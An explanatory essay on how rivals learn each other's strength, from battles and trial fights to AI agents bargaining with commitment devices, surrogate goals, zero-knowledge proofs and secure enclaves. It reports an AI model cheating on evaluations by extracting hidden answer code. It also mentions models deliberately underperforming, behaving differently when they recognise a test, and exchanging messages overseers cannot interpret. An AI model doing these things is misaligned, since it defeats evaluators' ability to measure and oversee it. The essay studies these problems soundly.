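A state that fights battle after battle resembles an animal in the sequential assessment game. Both learn about their rival from repeated clashes, which drain them and give unreliable evidence, and both can stop before fighting to the finish. But a stag can only stay or leave, so he needs enough evidence to justify giving up everything, whereas a state can concede a little more after each defeat.

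This difference should matter most when rivals are equal. Evenly matched animals tend to fight longest, since neither has a good reason to leave. Two evenly matched states, by contrast, could divide the territory in half as soon as both realized they were equal. Ramsay found that the chance of a war ending spiked when the two sides had equal military resources. But the curve was so irregular that he considered whether the model was fitting noise, and the spike disappeared when he allowed for differences between wars and decades.

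States also have more ways to mislead each other between battles. They can make unreasonable demands, refuse offers they would like to accept or leak false intelligence. Ramsay treats battles as a source of information that a state can't manipulate, because an army can't fight better than it is able to. But it can fight worse, or keep its best troops out of sight, as China did in Korea before its main attack. Battles are therefore better evidence of an opponent's minimum strength than of its maximum.

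The last rise in Ramsay's curve also has a parallel in animals that quit when they reach their own limits. If two armies stop because one is exhausted, their agreement to stop doesn't mean that they compared their strength accurately.

### Could a small fight predict a large one?

Fey proved in *Learning to Fight* (2015) that a limited number of unreliable signals about strength can make war more likely than no signals would, although enough signals eventually make peace more likely. If battles bring rivals' beliefs together, deliberately fighting one or two small ones and settling on the result might save lives, but it could also raise the risk of war.

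The battle example shows how this can happen. Suppose A and B agree to a trial of one or more small battles that cost almost nothing. Afterwards A makes a single offer, and if B refuses, they fight the final battle. A can offer 0.56, which B will accept whether it is strong or weak, or 0.26, which only a weak B will accept. A does better on average with the low offer unless it is at least 79% sure that B is strong. The chance that the dispute ends in the final battle is then:

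| Small battles in the trial | Chance of the final battle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 20 | 6% |

One trial battle changes nothing, because A makes the low offer whatever the result. Two help if B wins both, because A then makes the generous offer. But a third makes war more likely again, because B may lose it after winning the first two, and A will then go back to the low offer. If A had been 80% sure from the start that B was strong, it would have made the generous offer without a trial, and there would have been no war. In that case, a single trial battle would raise the risk of war from zero to 32%.

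A trial is also useful only if it tests what would decide the larger war. The fight between equal numbers at Thyrea did not do this. A state might send its best unit even if the rest of its army were poor, or hold back a new weapon for the larger war. Both sides would have to agree to send forces like those they would use in that war, and each would have a reason not to.

Even a perfect trial of strength might not reveal how much each side is willing to suffer. In the screening example, A learned how badly fighting would hurt B because refusing an offer led to a battle, which B would accept only if fighting hurt it little. If the battle had been almost harmless, B would have refused the low offer either way. Rivals would like a trial to do as little harm as possible, but a nearly harmless one can't show which of them would give up first in a destructive war. If Ramsay is right that fighting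 mainly screens out states that were bluffing, much of what real battles reveal is how much each side is willing to suffer.

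## Could AI agents settle a dispute by its predicted outcome?

A trial of strength between armies is hard to trust because either side can hold forces back and neither has to accept the result. AI agents, programs that pursue goals on their own, might one day find such trials easier to trust. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) suggest that computer systems could become much better than people at showing each other how they work and at making promises that depend on what the other side does. They add that current systems lack the abilities their theory requires, so proposals for settling AI disputes by forecast are still theoretical.

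### Merging instead of fighting

In his essay *The Hour I First Believed*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined two superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people, that meet in space. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips, the other into thumbtacks. If both know that the paperclip AI would win a war 60% of the time, they could rewrite themselves as a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. *Values handshakes*, an online entry last edited in 2021, quotes the passage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* credits the idea of merging two agents' goals to Dai, who wrote about it in 2009.

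If each AI would lose a tenth of the prize by fighting, as in the earlier examples, the paperclip AI can expect 0.5 of the prize from war and 0.6 from the merger, and the thumbtack AI can expect 0.3 and 0.4. A treaty that divided the universe 60–40 would avoid the same loss. Alexander prefers a merger because some resources may be better for paperclips and others for thumbtacks. Suppose a ton of iron makes 10 boxes of paperclips or 5 of thumbtacks, and a ton of brass makes 5 boxes of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If each AI takes half a ton of each metal, each makes 7.5 boxes. A successor that owned both tons could make 10 boxes of each product.

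The two AIs would have to define the successor's goal carefully. If the successor valued each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4, and both took the same material to make, it would make only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would get nothing and would have done better to fight. Each AI would also have to hand over everything it controls, and either could gain by secretly keeping some of its factories.

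### A simulated war with a binding result

The merger assumes that both AIs agree on the odds. If they don't, they could agree beforehand to accept the result of a simulated war, an idea that has come up in online discussions of such agents. Another suggestion is to fight a real war over 1% of the resources, with the winner taking the rest.

In the earlier example, A puts its chance of winning at 80% and B puts its own at 60%, so no division satisfies both. Each would lose 0.1 by fighting a real war but nothing by simulating one, so both prefer the simulation. They don't have to agree on the odds, as long as each believes it is as likely to win the simulation as a real war.

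If 1% of the resources decides who gets everything in the small war, each side has as much reason to commit all its forces as it would in a full war. To keep the war small, the two sides would need to limit the forces each could bring, and a limit can favour the weaker side, as equal numbers did at Thyrea.

A simulation also needs accurate information about both sides, including any secret weapons. Suppose A is certain to win unless B has a way to crash A's computers, in which case the war is an even match. A thinks there is a 50% chance that B has such a weapon. By spending 0.05 on a search, A could find the flaw the weapon relies on and repair it. A's choices are then:

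| What A does | A's average |
|---|---|
| accepts the result of a simulation | 0.75 |
| fights without searching | 0.65 |
| searches, then fights | 0.85 |

If a neutral forecaster announced that B had an even chance, A would realize that B had a weapon and start searching for it. Before the forecaster ran the simulation, both sides would therefore have to sign a treaty covering every possible result. But A would rather search and fight than sign, unless searching reduced its payoff by more than 0.15.

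B can't solve this by offering A better terms. A needs an average of at least 0.85 to give up the search, which leaves B at most 0.15. But B has the weapon half the time and can then get 0.4 by attacking before A searches, so B needs an average of at least 0.2. No treaty can give both rivals enough. Uncertainty serious enough to cause a war can therefore also prevent the rivals from agreeing to a test.

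### What silence gives away

Each side could also prove how strong it is through *verifiable disclosure*, which means revealing information in a form the receiver can check. If B can do this, it may have to, because A will draw conclusions from B's silence.

Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. If A assumes that a silent B has the average chance, 50%, B will prove its strength whenever its chance is 60% or 80%. The average among those that stay silent then falls to 30%, so a B with a 40% chance does better to prove its strength too. Only the weakest B stays silent, so A can infer from silence that B's chance is 20%. Economists call this *unravelling*, and DiGiovanni and Clifton trace the result to work published in 1981 and later. Because of it, the ability to prove strength is often enough to remove the uncertainty that leads to war.

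Unravelling can stop partway if A doesn't know whether B can prove anything. Suppose half of the agents at each level of strength have no proof. A silent agent could then be a strong one without proof, and the average chance of winning among silent agents is about 43%. An agent with a 40% chance therefore prefers to stay silent. An agent with an 80% chance but no proof is treated as if it had a 43% chance, and may have to fight.

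Being able to prove strength can also leave an agent worse off on average. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with an attacker and a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Their payoffs depend on what the attacker does:

| The attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
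| major attack | defender 0, attacker −2 | defender −10, attacker 3 |
| minor attack | defender 2, attacker 1 | defender 2, attacker 2 |
| no attack | defender 3, attacker 2 | defender 3, attacker 0 |

If the attacker can't tell whether the defender is strong or weak, a minor attack gives it the best average payoff, 1.5, and the defender gets 2 in both cases. An AI adviser is then added that knows the defender's strength, tries to help the defender, and can only make public statements that the attacker can check. When the defender is strong, the adviser proves it and the attacker stays away. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The strong defender's payoff rises from 2 to 3, but the weak defender's falls from 2 to −10, so the defender's average payoff drops from 2 to −3.5.

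The defender would do better if the adviser could commit in advance to say nothing. Without that commitment, the adviser will always speak up for a strong defender. The same would be true of a defender that could prove its own strength.

Mattsson and colleagues show that such games exist, but not that they are common. The attacker and defender in their example also can't make deals. If they could transfer payoffs, a weak defender could accept a minor attack and give the attacker slightly more than 1 in return for not launching a major one. The defender would then end up with almost 1 instead of −10.

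### Revealing strength on conditions

Proof can also expose something a rival could exploit. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, a country's army may be strong or weak, and the country has a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors measuring the army would also learn where the weak point was. Without that information, the rival wouldn't risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one.

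Suppose B wins a war 60% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong B then needs a share of at least 0.5, and a weak one 0.2. If A thinks there is only a 25% chance that B is strong, it does better to offer 0.2 and risk a war. That gives A 0.675 on average, while a safe offer of 0.5 leaves it with 0.5. A strong B could let the inspectors in and get an offer of 0.5. But if it would then lose 0.15 to a sneak attack on its weak point, it would end up with 0.35, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

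DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*. B commits to reveal its strength only if A commits to leave the weak point alone and give B, say, 0.55. A strong B then gets 0.55 instead of 0.5, and A gets 0.45 instead of 0.3.

With such promises, each side could easily end up waiting for the other to commit first. In the theory, the agents avoid this by all handing in a "commitment device" at the same moment. Each device checks whether the others are exactly the ones in the agreed plan. If they are, it reveals its owner's information and carries out the plan. If one agent hands in a different device, the other agents share information among themselves, tell that agent nothing, and punish it.

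DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these devices can support any outcome that meets two conditions. Some joint plan must be able to produce it, and each agent, given what it knows about itself, must expect at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it and hiding their information. These outcomes include every efficient one, meaning every outcome that can't be improved for one agent without making another worse off. A war that both sides would rather replace with a treaty is never efficient. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

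- The agents start with the same beliefs about what each of them might be like.
- An agent can prove the truth about itself and cannot prove anything false.
- It can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the other agents' devices.
- All the agents trust the same source of random numbers, in case the plan calls for a lottery.

The theorem shows that peaceful outcomes can be stable, but it doesn't guarantee that the agents will find one. When B is strong, any share between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both sides, but they may prefer different devices because they want different shares. The simplest devices also fail to recognize a partner that would behave exactly as required but has different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote programs that avoid this problem, though with a slightly weaker guarantee that no agent can gain by deviating.

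B may not have to reveal everything. If it could prove, without showing why, that it would win 60% of the time, the two sides could hold a binding lottery at those odds. B could then expect 0.6 from the lottery instead of 0.5 from a war, and A could expect 0.4 instead of 0.3. A would never learn where the weak point was, so A wouldn't have to promise to leave it alone.

### Making threats harmless

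Some proposals aim to limit the damage when negotiations fail. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent runs Bob's business and a competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

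Bob could instead give his agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that draws threats away from what he cares about. He makes the agent want to prevent Alice from burning $100 as much as it wants to prevent her from spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money, with the same chance of success and the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses her demand, she burns the money and Bob is unharmed. Rattlesnakes that wrestle instead of biting also replace a dangerous fight with a safer one, though in their case both rivals benefit.

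Neither Alice nor Bob has to work out who would win a conflict, which is a major advantage over a settlement based on the odds. But Alice must believe that the agent cares about burned money, or she will go back to the original threat. Even if she believes it, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat when both work equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful threat.

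Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents built on language models can have such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether an agent gave in equally often to both. Simply telling the model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better, and about equally well:

- They trained the model further on examples, so that it answered a threat to burn money as it would have answered the ordinary threat.
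- They had the model identify a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation, in three separate conversations. In the last one, the model didn't know that the original threat was harmless.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects, such as agents trying to stop people from burning money when there was no threat. The results are encouraging, but the training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and the agents could only give in or refuse. The tests measured how the agents responded, and it would be harder to convince a real Alice that they would respond that way.

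Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a dispute that leaves every side at least as well off however the dispute would have gone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate another kind with the game of Chicken, in which two players approach each other and each either dares to keep going or swerves. If both expect the other to swerve, neither will accept a compromise. They may be able to agree on a substitute game, however:

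| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| one dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

In the substitute game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and a binding agreement translates the two choices into real actions. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. The other improvements are possible because the second player can also concede, an option it would never normally choose. If it concedes, the first player gets 8 and the second gets 0. This is a larger total than any other outcome gives, and the first player can transfer part of the 8 to the second.

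The players should choose as they would have in the original game, because each payoff in the substitute is half the original plus 2.5. In both games, a player gains by daring only if the chance that its rival dares is below one in six. Every outcome is at least as good as before, so both players can accept the substitute even if they disagree about who would back down. But the method requires a better outcome that the players weren't already using, and an agreement that neither can break. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made such improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games.

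### Why might AI agents fight anyway?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that even highly capable AIs might not avoid conflicts they would all regret. One possible reason is that the power to make unbreakable promises can backfire. Suppose two equally strong agents each commit, before learning what the other has done, to refuse any share below 60%. Their demands add up to 120%, so they fight, even though both know the odds are even. Unlike Fearon's states, which fight because they can't commit themselves, these agents fight because they committed too early.

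*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes a solution called renegotiation. Each agent adds a step to its program that switches to an outcome better for both, but only if the original programs would have clashed and the other program has a matching step. An agent that expects a generous fallback has less to lose by making an extreme demand, so the choice of fallback matters.

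Clifton and colleagues also warn that conflicts that seem harmful to people may not be harmful to the AIs involved. An agent might value a rival's defeat for its own sake. Suppose A would win 60% of the time and B would lose 0.1 by fighting, but A would enjoy the war itself enough to count it as a gain of 0.25. A would then refuse any share below 0.85, while B would offer at most 0.7, so they could fight even if both predicted the outcome perfectly. A surrogate goal wouldn't help against such an agent, because it wants to hurt its rival and burning money wouldn't do that.

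If agents divide resources according to their odds of winning a war, they have a reason to arm. Leeson's formula for litigants who hire champions shows how much this could waste. Suppose two agents each value the whole prize at 1, and each gets a share equal to its fraction of their combined spending on weapons. Each then does best to spend 0.25. They divide the prize equally without a fight, but together they have spent half its value on weapons. Agents that foresaw this could agree on equal shares at the start and not arm. Each would then need to check that the other wasn't secretly building weapons, and to trust that the other wouldn't reopen the deal if it later gained an advantage.

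Finally, proof of great strength may provoke an attack instead of a concession. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider this danger between states. Some people expect powerful AI to give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning it could get its way in any dispute and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible. But other governments that feared for their countries' survival might attack before the United States obtained it, as a declining state does in Powell's theory.

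Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure these governments. It could promise publicly not to threaten their survival, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. But that damage may seem trivial compared with what a country could gain from overwhelming power. Even a sincere promise may mean little under new leaders, or once the current ones get used to that power. More effective guarantees would make an attack on another country's survival difficult or impossible, but some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

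They think the United States can more easily reassure rivals while they are unsure how strong it will become and what it would do with its strength. Suppose a rival would attack first if it saw more than a 10% chance of being destroyed later. It thinks the United States has a 40% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and, if it does, a 20% chance of using that advantage to destroy the rival. The risk is therefore 8%, so the rival waits. If the United States proved that it was certain to gain the advantage, the risk would rise to 20% and the rival would attack. To prevent this, the United States would have to convince the rival that it was no more than 10% likely to use the advantage this way.

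## How could an AI system prove its strength without giving it away?

In some of the previous section's examples, an agent could prove its strength whenever it wanted to. A real agent would have to measure its strength and convince its rival that the measurement was genuine. It might also need to hide how its weapons or methods work. Doing one of these well doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a general who lets the enemy walk around his base gives strong evidence of his army's strength, but he also reveals how it operates.

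### One system, several scores

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

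| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| not at all (it discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. At 11.3 hours, the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would look far stronger than Opus 4.6. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if you want to know whether a model can do a job properly. But in a war, breaking into a hidden file might count as strength, though a trick that works on METR's tests may not work on a rival's computers.

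The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The first harness treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, but an opponent would probably face Astra with all the tools its maker can give it.

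The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the standard harness. OpenAI had already disputed Sol's low scores in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol solved all six levels of one game with OpenAI's own harness, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The two sides disagreed about what should count, as Sparta and Argos did after the fight at Thyrea.

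Even an agreed score can be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3-hour horizon could then be anything from 5 to 26 hours. Such an error would probably shift all models the same way, so it matters less when judging which of two models is ahead.

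*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. A system may also underperform on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence of what it can do than a high one.

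### From a score to the odds of winning

Rivals who want to settle a dispute based on the likely result of a conflict need to know each side's chance of winning. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein notes that there is no obvious way to convert the percentage of test questions an AI answers correctly into its chance of victory. He expects a conflict between AI and people to be especially hard to predict because no such war has ever happened, the fighting might be over computer networks instead of land, and some weapons would work against only one side. A biological weapon, for example, may not harm an AI.

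Goldstein accepts that uncertainty alone doesn't cause a war, because both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But he thinks people and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and that people may be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AI as a docile tool. Bluffing should also work better when neither side knows much about the truth. Two AI systems built in similar ways might have less trouble agreeing, though they would still have no past wars to learn from.

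Tests may mislead even about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than their time horizons suggest. Tests probably predict performance in a conflict even less well, because an opponent is trying to make the system fail.

### Comparing secrets

Suppose two rivals have solved these problems and each knows its own strength on an agreed scale. They may still want to compare strengths without revealing them. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed this as a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without saying how much they have.

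An example with boxes shows how two AI systems, A and B, could compare their strength without revealing it exactly. Suppose strength runs from grade 1 to grade 5, A is grade 4 and B is grade 3. A prepares five sealed boxes, numbered 1 to 5, and puts a note in each that says whether A's grade is at least that number. The notes in boxes 1 to 4 read "yes" and the note in box 5 reads "no". B takes the boxes into another room, opens only box 3, which matches its own grade, and destroys the rest. The note reads "yes", so B knows that A is at least as strong, but not whether A is grade 3, 4 or 5. When B announces the answer, A learns only that B is no stronger than grade 4. Cryptographers have replaced the boxes with mathematics that stops B from opening more than one box and stops A from seeing which box B opened.

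A could just as easily bluff by filling the boxes as if it were grade 5, because the method keeps the inputs secret but doesn't check whether they are true. The inputs would have to come from a test that both sides trust.

The answer can also reveal a rival's exact strength. To divide a prize, the rivals need to know the odds as well as who is stronger, and cryptographers can compute the odds from hidden inputs too. Suppose both rivals know that A's chance of winning is a/(a + b), where a and b are their strengths. If A's strength is 3 and the computed chance is 60%, A can work out that B's strength is 2. The computation would reveal less if it held a binding lottery at those odds and announced only the winner.

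### Proving that a warhead is real

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed using one in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors need to confirm that a warhead is real before a country dismantles it, but the country won't let them see its design.

The inspectors need one warhead that they already trust, perhaps because they picked it at random from the country's missiles. They send neutrons through this warhead and through the object they are checking, and a detector behind each counts how many come out at every point. These counts would reveal the design, so the country secretly loads both detectors with starting counts that cancel it out. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at some point, the country starts the detectors at 700 there. Both should end at 1,000,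 at that point and everywhere else, and a uniform 1,000 contains no information about the design. (Real counts would vary a little by chance.)

If the object is a fake that lets 450 neutrons through, its detector ends at 1,150. The country could try to hide this by starting that detector at 550. But the inspectors decide at random which detector goes behind which object, after the country has loaded and sealed both. Half the time, the detector that starts at 550 goes behind the trusted warhead and ends at 850. If the inspectors repeat the test ten times with freshly loaded detectors, a fake has about one chance in a thousand of passing every time.

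The test shows that the object matches a trusted warhead, but not how powerful either one is. An AI developer could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model scored at least 80% on an agreed test, without revealing how the model works. The rival would still have to judge what that score meant for a conflict.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) raises two further problems with proving one property at a time. First, a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline may think it is a forklift when it is actually an elephant. Similarly, a rival can only ask for proof of the abilities it has thought of. Second, the proven fact may itself be the secret. The paper's example is from the Second World War, when the mere news that the Americans had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have steered other countries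 away from dead ends. An AI that proved it could break a certain code would likewise give its rival a reason to change the code.

### Handing over a copy

Unlike a stag or a state, an AI could give its rival a copy of itself to test. If the rival runs the copy on its own machines, where no one outside can help it, a strong performance is good evidence that the original AI has at least that ability. The original can't give a copy abilities that it lacks itself, much as a small toad can't produce a deep croak.

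However, the rival can't be sure it has a true copy. The owner might hand over a weaker version, or one trained for the test, and keep a better one running elsewhere. The copy might also recognize that it was being tested and behave differently. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. A copy also doesn't show how many others its owner can afford to run, which could matter more in a conflict than how good each one is. Finally, a rival with a true copy can search it for weaknesses or put it to work.

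### Inspectors who can't forget

An AI developer can avoid giving a rival a copy by showing its secrets to a trusted inspector who reports only the conclusion. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to information about how the company trains its models, results from unreleased models and staff interviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying this could help other developers speed up.

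METR published its conclusion without revealing the secrets, but readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar limitation, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. An inspector between two hostile powers would face much more pressure and would remember everything it had seen.

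### Negotiating in a sealed room

An AI agent can forget. Stephenson and colleagues use this to solve an old problem for inventors, which is that a buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer has to pay. Their solution relies on a *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment. This is hardware that runs a program so that its owner cannot read or alter the data inside, while outsiders can check which program ran. The sale goes as follows:

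1. The inventor gives the invention to an AI agent in the enclave, and the buyer gives its own agent a budget.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, which can examine all of it.
3. The agents bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the enclave sends the invention to the buyer and the money to the inventor.
5. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything, and the buyer has learned nothing about how the invention works.

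Suppose the invention is worth 10 with the buyer's investment, but the inventor alone could make only 4 from it. Without the enclave, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 4, while the buyer gets 0. In the enclave, the agents split the extra 6 equally, so the buyer pays 7 and keeps 3. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the agents make no mistakes and the enclave is secure enough, the inventor does best by revealing everything. They also allow for some mistakes, because the budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay and the inventor's agent can reject a price that is too low.

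### Generals who forget

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and lets others see that the person has taken it. In their war example, each country sends a general to the other's base. The generals inspect all the weapons, including secret ones, negotiate based on how a war would go, and then forget what they saw. Neither side has to hide anything, because the other can't use its secrets in a later attack. For AI agents, an enclave that deletes their memory would serve the same purpose as the pill.

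This would help the strong country in the previous section that kept inspectors out because they would have found its weak point. It could show everything to an agent that would then forget the weak point, and the rival would learn only the terms of the deal.

Even if the agents forget what they learned, both sides still know when talks have failed. A could tell its agent to walk out unless B turns out to have a secret weapon. If the agent returned without a deal, A could infer that B had no such weapon, and attack. To prevent this, B could insist on checking the program of A's agent before talks began, and both sides could require their agents to accept any division within agreed limits.

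An enclave also can't help if one side does better by staying out of it. In the previous section's example of a weapon that might crash A's computers, A preferred to search for the flaw and then fight, and it could do so without seeing the weapon. An enclave can release a payment automatically, but it can't make an army leave a province. Schlegel and Sun say that, in theory, war shouldn't happen if both sides have complete information and their interests don't conflict with those of the people fighting for them. That leaves out Powell's cases, in which fully informed states fight because one can't trust the other to keep a deal. Schlegel and Sun also cite the 300 champions of Sparta and Argos as a case of two states avoiding full-scale conflict, but by the ancient account the full armies fought the next day.

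### Can both sides trust the hardware?

Intel, AMD and ARM already offer enclaves for ordinary processors, and Schlegel and Sun cite a test in which the protection on Nvidia's Hopper chips slowed AI models by no more than 7%. The two also list attacks that researchers demonstrated between 2016 and 2018. An attacker may not need to read the protected data directly. For example, a program takes slightly longer to fetch data that it hasn't used recently, so its timing can reveal what it is working on. Attackers can also track which parts of memory the program uses, or exploit the way a processor starts work that may turn out not to be needed. Programmers can reduce these leaks, but Stephenson and colleagues warn that someone with physical access to the machine poses a further risk.

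They suggest splitting the secret among five companies that run enclaves, so that at least three would have to conspire to steal it. They estimate that a company caught stealing it would lose about $7.5 billion in business, and that three conspirators would have a 4.4% chance of being caught. On average, each conspirator would lose 4.4% of $7.5 billion, or about $330 million, and gain nearly a third of the secret's value. Stealing the secret would therefore be profitable if it were worth more than about $1 billion.

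Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and a higher chance of detection would raise the limit considerably. Even so, the secrets that decide wars may be worth far more than $1 billion. A government that controlled one of the companies might also not mind losing the business. Two rival powers would need hardware that neither had built or could tamper with, or a way to check each other's chips.

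### How do today's agents behave?

An agent that negotiates in an enclave also has to recognize that it is safe there. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model played the agent of an inventor and answered a buyer's question about the invention. The researchers used ten inventions and four versions of the instructions, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored every answer, including its own, for how much it revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

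| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average score |
|---|---|
| it was not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| it was in an enclave | 0.45 |
| it was in an enclave, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| it was in an enclave, but a security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven revealed more than they had after an unsupported claim that the agent was in an enclave, and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.57 to 0.16. On average, the unsupported claim had about six times as much effect as a passed check, which is worrying because a dishonest rival could make the same claim.

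However, none of the agents was in a real enclave, and the "check" was only a tool that returned "true" or "false", so a model that ignored it may have been sensibly cautious. Bottazzi and Park also assume that an agent reveals more because it feels safer. In their earlier trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and plan secret moves, agents with access to such protected talks formed fewer and weaker alliances. They suspect that the agents didn't understand or trust the protection.

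Other experiments let agents send each other messages without having to back them up. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two agents decide in each round whether to attack. An agent does best by attacking a rival that holds back and worst by holding back when the rival attacks, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Chupilkin ran the game 80 times without messages and 80 times with them, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. War broke out in 65% of games without messages and 42.5% of games with them.

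Chupilkin concludes that messages reduced conflict by allowing signals and reciprocity, but the timing of the wars makes this doubtful. Of the 52 wars without messages, 51 began in the first round, as did 33 of the 34 wars with messages. As he describes the game, agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on, so the whole drop in wars came before any agent had received a signal. The agents may have held back because they expected to be able to coordinate later. In 27 of the 34 wars with messages, one agent attacked while the other held back.

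In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) ran 26,880 games with four other models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. In some games the agents could talk in English, and in others they could exchange only strings of numbers with no agreed meaning. Messages changed the payoffs in most games, but not in a predictable direction. When at least one agent was told to be selfish, messages tended to reduce cooperation. Agents responded to numbers chosen by another agent, but random numbers had little or no effect. People found the agents' numbers hard to interpret, so the owners of two negotiating agents might not be able to tell what the agents were signalling to each other.

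The agents in these three studies did not differ in strength, and none of the studies tested the whole process, from proving strength to reaching a settlement. A full test would give each agent a real but hidden ability to win a conflict and a way to prove that ability in an enclave. The agents would then try to agree on a division based on their odds of winning, and a real conflict would follow if they failed.
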